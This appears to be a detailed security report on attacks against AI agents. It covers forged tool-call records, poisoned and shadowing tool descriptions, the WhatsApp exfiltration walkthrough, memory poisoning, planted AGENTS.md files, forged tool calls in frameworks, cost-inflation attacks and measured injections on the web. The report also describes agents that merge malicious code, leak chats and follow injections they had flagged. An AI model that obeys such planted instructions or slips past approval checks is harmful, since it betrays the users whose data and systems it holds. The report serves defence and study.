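The user asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it (add it to the project) if it looks good. The attacker has written the pull request's description to look like the record of a tool call that already fetched the code, but the code it shows is invented and harmless. All three coding agents reviewed the invented code and moved to merge the real code, which contained a malicious script.

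The attacker has to know how the product lays out its data. Anyone who runs the product can see much of this layout, but the vendor's servers create the format for tool calls, and the researchers had to jailbreak the models to extract it. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though some took more effort than others.

In tests on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, attacks that planted forged data in structured records, such as emails and GitHub comments, succeeded 31% to 43% of the time. Attacks through web pages succeeded 33% to 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates on web pages, and the two OpenAI models had the highest. The web results are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so they may rest on as few as 15 attacks per model. Newer models have replaced all six.

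OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. In July 2026, Choi told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix. There were no public reports of the attack being used outside research.

### Why defences trained to spot commands miss forged data

Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent built on GPT-5.2, alongside 935 of the benchmark's existing attacks, which plant instructions. With no added defence, the planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forged data 49.1%.

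| Added defence | What it does | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for text that resembles an injected command | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Looks for actions that depart from the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
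| Progent | Blocks tool calls that break a written policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict version | Tracks where each piece of data came from | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected 35% of the planted instructions but none of the 108 forgeries, because a false sender's name contains no command to detect.

AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, and here they match, because the user wanted the maintainer's fix and the agent applied what looked like it. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 attacks for human review but gave the right reason for only one, so in the other 13 the reviewer would have looked for the wrong problem.

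The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random tags, the agent still completed 83.3%. The tags failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list, for example when it added up a set of transactions and included a forged one.

The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% is probably larger than the real difference between the two kinds of attack. The planted instructions were already public, whereas the forgeries were new and fitted to the exact data format. CAISI's hijacking study showed that this advantage can be large. The forged-data results also count some false statements in the agent's answer as successes, and these are usually less serious than a harmful action. Even so, the test shows that a defence can stop nearly all known instructions and still miss about half of these forgeries.

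### What the approval prompts showed

Claude in Chrome requests the user's approval before it clicks, and the three coding agents do so by default before they run a command. Choi and colleagues' attacks succeeded because the approval prompts left out the one fact the user needed or repeated the attacker's version of it.

| Forged fact | What the prompt showed | What the user needed to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
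| A button's identifier | That Claude wanted to click on the site | Which button it would click |
| A maintainer's name | The command, described as the maintainer's suggestion | Who really wrote the comment |
| The record of a check | A command to merge pull request 6 | That the agent had never fetched the code |

The deceived agent wrote the explanation for the second prompt, so reading it carefully would only have reassured the user. A suspicious user could have checked GitHub, but people use an agent partly to avoid doing that.

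The surrounding software had the correct information in all three cases. Its internal list linked the number to the "Buy Now" button, GitHub's reply included the comment's real author, and the log contained no call to fetch the code. An approval prompt built from these records would give a careful user a fair chance of noticing the attack, but it would not help people who have chosen to approve everything automatically.

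TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack on Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs hid a small, unusually encoded program in an email. Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode it, and only afterwards warned the owner that the email looked malicious. Meta patched the flaw through its bug bounty programme, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*.

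### Ten runs against Fable 5

Few demonstrations include a success rate. One exception is *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (July 2026), in which the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet repeated one attack ten times in fresh sessions. The user asked for a summary of a repository that contained only an introductory file.

The file held a puzzle whose solution led the agent to a website with more tasks, the last two of which involved running downloaded programs. The agent inspected one program carefully and found it harmless. The other had a time limit of a few seconds, and the agent ran it without inspecting it properly. In this test the hidden code only opened the computer's calculator, but it could have done anything the user could do.

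| Outcome | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent ran the hidden code | 4 |
| Safety classifiers switched the session to an Opus model, and the run ended | 4 |
| The agent found the hidden code and refused | 2 |

With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 12% to 74%. Fable 5 ran the code in four of the six sessions it handled to the end. The other four sessions, which switched to the fallback model, are not clearly safe, since a real user might have continued with that model, and veganmosfet found that Opus 4.8 ran the hidden code more reliably.

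Other conditions favoured the attacker. veganmosfet had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, and notes that running the agent in an isolated environment would mostly solve the problem. Before the ten runs, veganmosfet had also searched for wording that didn't trigger the classifiers, a search the post describes as difficult. The 40% is therefore the rate for the finished attack, and the post doesn't count the earlier versions that failed.

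### Planted text that stays in memory

ChatGPT can save notes about a user in its memory and read them in later conversations. It can also connect to services such as Gmail. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory once a conversation had used a connected service. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware reports getting around this restriction, which still let ChatGPT read its memory first and use a connected service afterwards.

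The attack required the user to share one file with ChatGPT. Hidden instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each question, even in new conversations. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led to harmful advice.

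After earlier attacks, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened. Radware's attack got around this restriction by supplying a set of complete addresses and leaking the data through the choice of which ones ChatGPT opened. The requests came from OpenAI's own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers would not have seen them.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version but does not give the number of attempts.

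A larger test suggests that memory attacks can be reliable if the attacker prepares well. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a single email that plants a false memory. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory, its reply gave the user no hint, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. They tested 56 cases on real agent software, with invented users and mail.

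| Agent | Checking mail in the background | Answering the user directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Simple handwritten emails that told the agent to silently save the memory never succeeded against either model. A tester who tried only those would have concluded that both agents were safe. The test started with the email already in the mailbox, so it doesn't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

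When the user also asked the agent to report its actions, the share of completely successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and delete the entry.

Attackers can also alter the memory files directly. Researchers at Cisco built a project whose installer overwrote Claude Code's memory files once the user had approved the installation. The agent later advised keeping a secret key in source code that other people could see, and gave no warning about the risk. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped these memories from entering the system prompt, where they had carried great weight. It also told Cisco that users are responsible for checking what they install. That is reasonable with regard to how the attack began, since the attacker's program was already running with the user's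 permissions. The poisoned memory mainly let the attack continue in a form that virus scanners are unlikely to recognise.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents take standing instructions from configuration files such as AGENTS.md. A website can make a browser save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, so an attacker may be able to plant one of these files there. An agent started in that folder treats the file as genuine. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* covers the October 2026 disclosure by the company Forever Security, which had found such a file on a customer's machine. The file, disguised as engineering notes, told the agent to install a malicious package and steal login tokens. The company's researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code.

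Forever Security argues that the vendors have nothing to patch, because the agents are supposed to obey this instruction file and the browser is allowed to save it. The company advises people not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they didn't write. Vendors could still reduce the risk by having the agent ask the user before it follows instructions from a folder that websites can write to, provided it also shows where the file came from.

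## Flaws in tool protocols and agent frameworks

An attacker who can't get text into a user's mail or files may still reach the agent through the software that connects the model to its tools. Some weaknesses in that software are ordinary bugs that an update fixes. Others exist because the model has to read tool descriptions that somebody else wrote.

### Instructions inside tool descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in a tool's description and demonstrated the attack on the coding agent Cursor.

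The team built a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also took a free-text note, and the tool's description contained instructions to fill that note with a configuration file and a private login key from the user's computer. It also included instructions to explain in detail how addition works, to keep the user from noticing. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor showed the user a dialog to confirm the call, but the dialog left out the part of the arguments that contained the key.

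A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, which researchers call a rug pull. In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. Invariant Labs tested this by connecting Cursor to both a trusted email server and the hostile server. According to the description of the hostile server's adding tool, all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's email there even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack didn't require the agent to call the adding tool.

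A poisoned description can also lie dormant until the user types a chosen phrase. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that is triggered by a phrase such as "thank you" and makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker. Someone who tries out the tool without typing the phrase would see nothing wrong.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

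A week after its first announcement, Invariant Labs combined a changed tool description with shadowing. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server that offered a fact of the day.

1. The user sees a harmless description of the fact tool and approves it.
2. The second time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description. The client, which is the part of the agent framework that talks to tool servers, doesn't tell the user.
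3. The new description claims that WhatsApp messages must go through a proxy number, which belongs to the attacker, and must include the user's recent chats as proof of identity.
4. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The agent calls the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and adds the chats.
5. The client asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows a phone number and what looks like the single word "Hi", because the stolen text begins far to the right, outside the visible part of the field.

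Running the attacker's server in an isolated environment would not have prevented the leak, because the server only supplied text. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent it either, since the attacker was the recipient. But the agent could leak only chats it had already listed, and a user who checked the phone number could have stopped the message. Invariant Labs did not report a success rate.

In a second experiment, the attacker had no server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but the team found this attack harder and had to format the text like the end of a message record. They suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. In the experiment described earlier, Sakib and colleagues found this for Gemini 3 Flash but the reverse for GPT-4.1.

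Invariant Labs recommend pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of each approved description and checks it before using the tool. Pinning would have stopped the attack at the second step. It doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, and the user may not have seen the malicious part. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows that invisible characters can make the text a person approves differ from the text the model reads.

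### Tests of clients, registries and skills

Better clients could catch some of this. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven clients in November 2025 with four kinds of poisoned tool, which read private files, logged the user's activity, created phishing links or ran remote code. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users still had to scroll sideways to read long ones. Seven months earlier, the WhatsApp demonstration had exploited the same need to scroll.

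Huang and colleagues found that the same model gave different results in different clients, and they conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their finding shows only that the client matters. To show that it matters more than the model, they would also have had to vary the model within each client and compare the two effects.

Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 live servers and 353 of their tools, to show how models differ. It tested 20 agents, using models that are now old. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and no model refused more than 3% of the attacks. An attack can also fail without a refusal if the agent ignores the hostile text or fails to carry it out.

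Outsiders can't inspect every server before connecting to it. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) collected the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code. Users can read these servers' descriptions but can't check what the tools do.

Malicious instructions are harder to filter out of skill files than out of tool descriptions. An instruction to read private files looks out of place in the description of a tool that adds numbers, but a skill consists largely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through skills, hides harmful steps among the ordinary ones. In a spreadsheet skill, for example, a supposed integrity check deletes the user's files. The attacks' success depended on the skill, and none worked through the code-review skill.

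Openly malicious skills seem to be a small share of those available. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that checked 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. That share is a poor measure of how many people installed the malicious skills.

### Chrome's guidance on WebMCP

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. A shop could provide a search tool so that the agent doesn't have to find the right box and button on the page. The agent may therefore read tool descriptions from any site it visits, often while the user is logged in to other sites.

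Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* covers two guides that Google's Chrome team published in 2026. The team warns of tool poisoning and of "contaminated outputs", in which a legitimate site's tool returns a malicious review or comment. It says the danger also exists without WebMCP, and that the probabilistic nature of language models makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself".

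Chrome recommends fixed rules outside the model. The browser agent should limit which sites it can interact with, cap the length of tool responses, ask the user before acting, and assume that a tool can change something unless its developer has marked it as read-only. Classifiers and a second model that reviews planned calls can add protection.

Some of these rules depend on labels that the website's developer supplies. These labels help against contaminated outputs on honest sites, where a shop can mark customer reviews as untrusted so that the agent treats them with care. But if an agent skips confirmation for tools labeled read-only, a hostile site can bypass the check by giving that label to a tool that places orders. Restricting which sites the agent can interact with doesn't have this weakness.

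### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model made

In all the attacks described so far, the model read something and then emitted a tool call. The framework should execute an action a only if the model produced it, written a = T_LLM(c) in the notation from the start. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, found frameworks that executed data in the right format without checking where it came from. They presented the flaws under the name CoreBreak at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

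The attack conditions varied widely between products, according to The Hacker News (2026). The CVE numbers below identify the publicly recorded flaws, and the scores rate their severity out of 10.

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software failed to check | Record and score | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | An account allowed to send requests to the agent | Whether the model had written the tool call in the last message | CVE-2026-18830, 8.6 | On Amazon's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
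| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK), tool confirmations | A way to add events to the session history | Whether an approval matched a real call awaiting approval | CVE-2026-18236, 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Google ADK, resumable mode | A way to submit a message containing a function call | Whether the model had written that call | No separate CVE | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Vercel's packages for Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | Whether a request really came from the approved helper program | CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651, 6.3 each | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28, 10 July |

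The Amazon flaw was the simplest. If a caller put a tool call in the final message of a request, the software ran the named tool at once. Amazon Web Services' bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) notes that the caller could use only the tools configured for that agent, so an attacker gained nothing from an agent with no tools.

Developers using Google's agent framework can require a person's approval before a tool runs, but a flaw let an attacker who could write to the session history forge that approval. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, adds that the framework also didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent running it.

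Vercel's software keeps some tools outside the sandbox where the coding agent works. It accepted requests to use them from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper. A malicious package inside the sandbox could include that path in its own command line, then look up secrets or deploy code. The attacker first had to get code running inside the sandbox, which helps explain the lower score.

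Safety training could not have prevented these attacks. A system prompt influences what the model writes, and an output filter inspects it. When a caller inserts a finished tool call, as on AgentCore, the model writes nothing, so neither safeguard has any effect.

All three companies now require better evidence that a call is genuine. AWS rejects tool calls that a caller supplies in the final message, Google compares an approval with the call recorded in the session, and Vercel issues a short-lived authorization that works once, for one tool with one exact input. These checks don't stop prompt injection. If the flyer in the email example causes the model to mark a message as read, the call passes the checks because the model did make it.

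One path remained open in Strands, the open-source Python toolkit on which AgentCore is built, according to Ingber and Ivgi. Strands still skips the model when the last message contains a tool call. In April, someone proposed removing this shortcut, but the maintainers closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS told the researchers that the behaviour is the customer's responsibility, not its own, and documented it instead of changing the code.

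The resulting page, Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, tells developers to build the message history themselves and never from anything a caller can influence. An application that follows this advice isn't exposed. But a developer who hasn't read the page could easily accept a saved conversation from a user's browser. Wysopal points out in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that security scanners won't warn about this, because they look for versions with known flaws and no version of Strands counts as fixed. Turning the shortcut off by default would protect those developers but break applications that rely on it.

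The published records don't address whether anyone used these flaws against a real system before the fixes.

### Ordinary bugs with an agent attached

Most recorded flaws in agent software are of types that programmers have known about for decades. In command injection, for instance, a program puts outside text into an operating-system command without neutralising it, so part of the text runs as a command. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) searched public records up to February 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws in MCP software, most of them command injection, remote code execution or path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder).

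Agents make such bugs more serious in two ways. First, the model that writes a tool's arguments may have read hostile text. An attacker can't reach a tool server over the internet if it runs only on the user's computer, but a planted email might get the agent to pass that server a harmful argument. Second, the software often holds many credentials. The security company Check Point found that an attacker could run code on a server running LangGraph, a popular agent framework, by using an SQL injection as part of a chain of attacks. The server could hold customer data, conversation histories and passwords for other systems. LangGraph's developers have fixed the flaws, which affected only certain self-hosted setups.

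An earlier scan of 7,973 live MCP servers examined only how they checked credentials. To look for more kinds of flaws, Padilla (*Exposed by Design*, 2026) confirmed 640 servers on the public internet in July and tested 414 of them with software that sends a range of harmless probes.

| Finding | Servers, of 414 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No OAuth, a standard for granting limited access | 380 | 91.8% |
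| Signs of tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Server can be made to fetch internal addresses | 29 | 7.0% |
| Passwords or tokens exposed | 18 | 4.3% |

The 92% in the first figure includes many servers that used a fixed token or key instead of OAuth, so not all of them were open to anyone. Some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess, though. The one scan that counted servers with no credential check on their tools found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Servers that refused the first connection for lack of credentials dropped out before the test, so the sample leaves out some of the best-protected ones. A server that returns public information may not need a login.

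The other rows count what the software flagged. Excluding authentication but including categories not shown here, the software raised 275 flags, which led to 68 security advisories. Some flags were probably false alarms or too minor to report, and several servers may run the same faulty package. At the time of writing, 19 advisories were public and the rest were still under embargo.

Repairs reach these servers slowly, if at all, because many are short-lived. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were gone three days later. An earlier source-code study of 1,899 servers, cited by Huang and colleagues, found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. These rates are lower than Padilla's, but the difference doesn't show a trend because the two studies examined different servers by different methods.

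*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes adding warnings to tool descriptions to help the model avoid dangerous arguments. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions in the study had any such information. Better descriptions could help until developers fix a server, but they depend on the model following them, whereas a fixed server rejects the dangerous argument every time.

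Even large vendors have had to repair the same component more than once. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a function that installs software packages for an agent. The function used a list of forbidden characters to block harmful package names, but the list was incomplete. A later bulletin from AWS (2026) announced another repair and told customers who couldn't upgrade not to pass the function any "untrusted or model-generated input", although functions in an agent toolkit normally receive model-generated input.

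Google's ADK had a similar history. OSV's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that anyone could run code on affected servers without an account. In September, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) listed another flaw with the same effect, rated 10 out of 10 and again caused by an incomplete list of forbidden items. This flaw affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0 where a common testing package was installed, so developers who had upgraded to 2.5.0 in July to close the CoreBreak flaws had to upgrade again.

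At the same Black Hat conference, Check Point's researchers presented eleven flaws in six frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Agent Framework. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) reports that most of them were of long-familiar types. Defenders already know how to find and fix such bugs.

### A tool server that runs up the bill

A hostile tool can also do harm while the agent does exactly what the user asked. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified tool servers to return the right result only after the agent had called the tool several times and written out a long filler list each time. If the agent shortened the list, it had to write it out again.

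The researchers used an automated search to find wording that made the procedure as expensive as possible while keeping the task successful. With τ for the sequence of calls and C(τ) for the number of tokens the model writes, the search aimed to

maximise E[C(τ)], subject to Pr(success) ≥ p_min

where p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. A limit of M tokens per response doesn't prevent this, because n calls can use up to n × M tokens.

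They tested six models on two sets of tool-use tasks. The table includes the largest and smallest increases.

| Model and task set | Tokens written normally | Tokens written under attack | Increase | Normal task success | Attack and task both succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% | 96.2% |
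| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The record 658-fold increase in tokens is due more to Mistral Large's low baseline than to the attack. The model wrote fewer tokens under attack than any other model on either task set, but it normally needed only 87. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, the attack would raise the cost of one task from under a tenth of a cent to about 57 cents. A company running 100,000 such tasks a day would notice the increase, though a single user perhaps never would.

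The calculation also leaves out the text the model reads, which providers charge for. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried a similar attack through a skill in a working copy of OpenClaw, where every call already carries a long system prompt and tool descriptions. The median number of input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4, depending on the model and the severity of the attack. Some agents avoided part of the work by writing a short script to produce the list. The two studies counted different things, so Zhou's figures aren't necessarily exaggerated, but 658 is a poor forecast of an actual bill. Zhou and colleagues ran their test in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool.

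Monitors that look for unsafe content flagged the attack in under 3% of runs because nothing in the text was harmful. A cap on tokens or calls limits the loss, but the attack tends to use whatever the cap allows, and a low cap also stops legitimate long tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each tool's resource use with its normal level. This should work for an addition tool that suddenly needs 50,000 tokens, but would be less reliable for tools whose legitimate use varies widely.

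### Which faults a patch can remove

| Weakness | What removes or limits it | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command injection, missing authentication | A corrected server or framework | Copies that nobody updates, and new bugs |
| Tool calls the model never made | A check that ties each call to the model's recorded output | Calls by a model that someone has deceived |
| Descriptions that change after approval | Pinning | Descriptions that were hostile from the start |
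| One tool's description altering the use of another | Separate sessions for separate servers | Tasks that need both servers at once |
| Inflated costs | A spending cap | Waste up to the cap |
| Hostile instructions in a description | Nothing fully, while the model reads the server's text | Any action the agent's permissions allow |

The flaws in the first three rows have definite fixes, because ordinary software can check an argument, a call's origin or a fingerprint and get the same answer every time. For example, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), a program in a WhatsApp tool server accepted requests without authentication, which let other software send messages and steal files. Version 0.2.1 fixed this. But updating the WhatsApp server can't fix the flaw in the last row, where another server's description misleads the agent about how to use the WhatsApp server.

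An organisation could avoid the last weakness by writing its own tool descriptions and never showing the model the server's. This is practical for a company with a dozen approved tools, but it gives up the protocol's main convenience, which is that agents can discover new tools. The model would also still receive the server's results, which can contain instructions too.

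## Attacks recorded in real use

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Evidence of what other people attempt comes from searching the public web for hostile text, counting alerts from security products, or investigating break-ins.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its threat-intelligence staff first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then checked whether suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These further checks were needed because most matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection.

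The remaining injections were mostly crude. As a joke, some website owners told AI readers to change their tone, and others asked for a favourable mention of their business. Some tried to keep agents away, one of them by luring agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the user's files. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work, and found few signs of the stronger data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

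Google gave no count for any category, so its study doesn't show what share were pranks or search manipulation. It reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting number, that could mean eight more pages on top of 25 or 8,000 more on top of 25,000. The figure compares detections in successive copies of the archive and doesn't measure whether any agent read or obeyed the text.

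Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection, then reviewed the 27,860 matches. They found 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 sites. One template appeared on 1,463 pages of two sites, so a single website owner could produce a rise like the one Google reported.

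Two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
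| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes. Of the 13 theft attempts, nine targeted only the system prompt.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and 1.8% came from visitors' comments and posts. The attack WASP simulates, in which a stranger plants text on someone else's site, is therefore rare in this sample. But Common Crawl contains no email and leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, where strangers write much of the text. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a clean page.

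About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Successive scans therefore count many of the same pages again, and Google's 32% measures growth in the number of malicious injections online at one time, not in the number people add each month.

Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether these texts work by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs. The rate was 0.6% for closed models and 4.2% for small open ones. For the small open models, it rose to 8% when software had reduced the page to plain text, which also removes the signs that the text was hidden. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the test did not measure the damage an injection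 could cause.

### Injections aimed at AI filters

Some of the clearest criminal uses target software that screens content for fraud. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents a scam page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve its advertising. Another page contained 24 injection attempts, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. A May 2026 bulletin from Check Point Research describes phishing emails with invisible text intended to get them past AI filters. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its platform meant to influence its detection systems in the same way.

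Fraudsters have good reason to start with filters, because a filter is certain to process their text and they only need it to return a wrong verdict. Someone who plants instructions for browser agents has to wait for an agent to visit, and that agent must have useful permissions.

### What a fivefold rise in detections measures

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts observed in May. Detections of short ones stayed roughly level. The increase is the most widely repeated figure from a security company, but it is based on traffic monitored by Check Point's own AI security products, which isn't a sample of all agents.

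Check Point infers the kind of attack from the length of the prompt. Planted instructions usually arrive inside a document or web page, so a rise in long malicious prompts is consistent with more indirect injection. The rise could also come from users pasting in long jailbreaks, or from false alarms. The report says that agents were reading more outside material over this period, and a detector that occasionally misreads a harmless passage will raise more false alarms as documents get longer.

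A rate near 1% is roughly a thousand times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and Acharya found injections. Corporate prompts differ from web pages, and attackers may well prefer email, but the gap is large enough that someone should check by hand how many of the flagged prompts were attacks.

Check Point, which sells protection against these attacks, used stronger wording in its press release than in its research summary. The summary says the pattern suggests that indirect injection is becoming "more operationally relevant", while the press release calls the increase consistent with injection becoming "a routine attack path".

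A correctly detected attack may still have failed because a filter blocked the text, the model ignored it, or the agent lacked the tool the attacker wanted to use. Alerts also omit the attacks that the detector missed, which are the most likely to have succeeded.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software that writes injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on closed forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. One sample was an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with an instruction to send the reader's spreadsheets to an outside address. A file-scanning service found nothing malicious in it. The calendar invitations could be more useful to an attacker because they appeared in the victim's calendar before being accepted.

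Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes the tools as experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the hidden text in that PDF. An advertisement shows that somebody hopes to sell the tool, but not that it works or that anyone has bought it. Cybersecurity Dive and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, covered the same findings in August, so their reports aren't independent confirmation.

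Proofpoint says attacks have started slowly because criminals still do well by deceiving people and have little reason to switch. That could change quickly once more companies give agents access to money and files.

### Malicious skills and altered memories

Public registries provide firmer evidence of harm because investigators can examine the malicious files. Check Point Research reports that a campaign called ClawHavoc put 44 skills containing disguised malware into the store for OpenClaw agents. The malware installed a password-stealing program, and the store recorded more than 12,500 downloads of the skills. The number of victims may be lower, since the count can include repeat downloads and downloads by researchers.

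The agent played a fairly small part in this. It gave criminals a new marketplace for distributing malware and gave users a reason to install it. Once installed, the malware stole passwords as it would have on any computer.

The Megalodon campaign hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon. According to the same report, its malware inserted itself into Claude Code and other AI coding tools so that it would survive a restart. The initial infection didn't depend on deceiving a model. Criminals are also exploiting ordinary bugs in agent software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

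The best-documented manipulation of assistants' memories came from legitimate businesses. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of hidden instructions in links labelled "Summarize with AI". One click could make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The link could do harm only if the assistant stored that note and acted on it later. The number of cases doesn't measure how many people clicked or received worse advice as a result.

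### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first incident report, which describes four main steps.

| Date | What happened, according to Binance | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | A wallet engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
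| September | Fake recruiters persuaded another employee to download a malicious coding assignment | None reported |
| 20 October | The attackers used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices | The AI tool helped them spread |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to deploy software that launched the theft | None reported |

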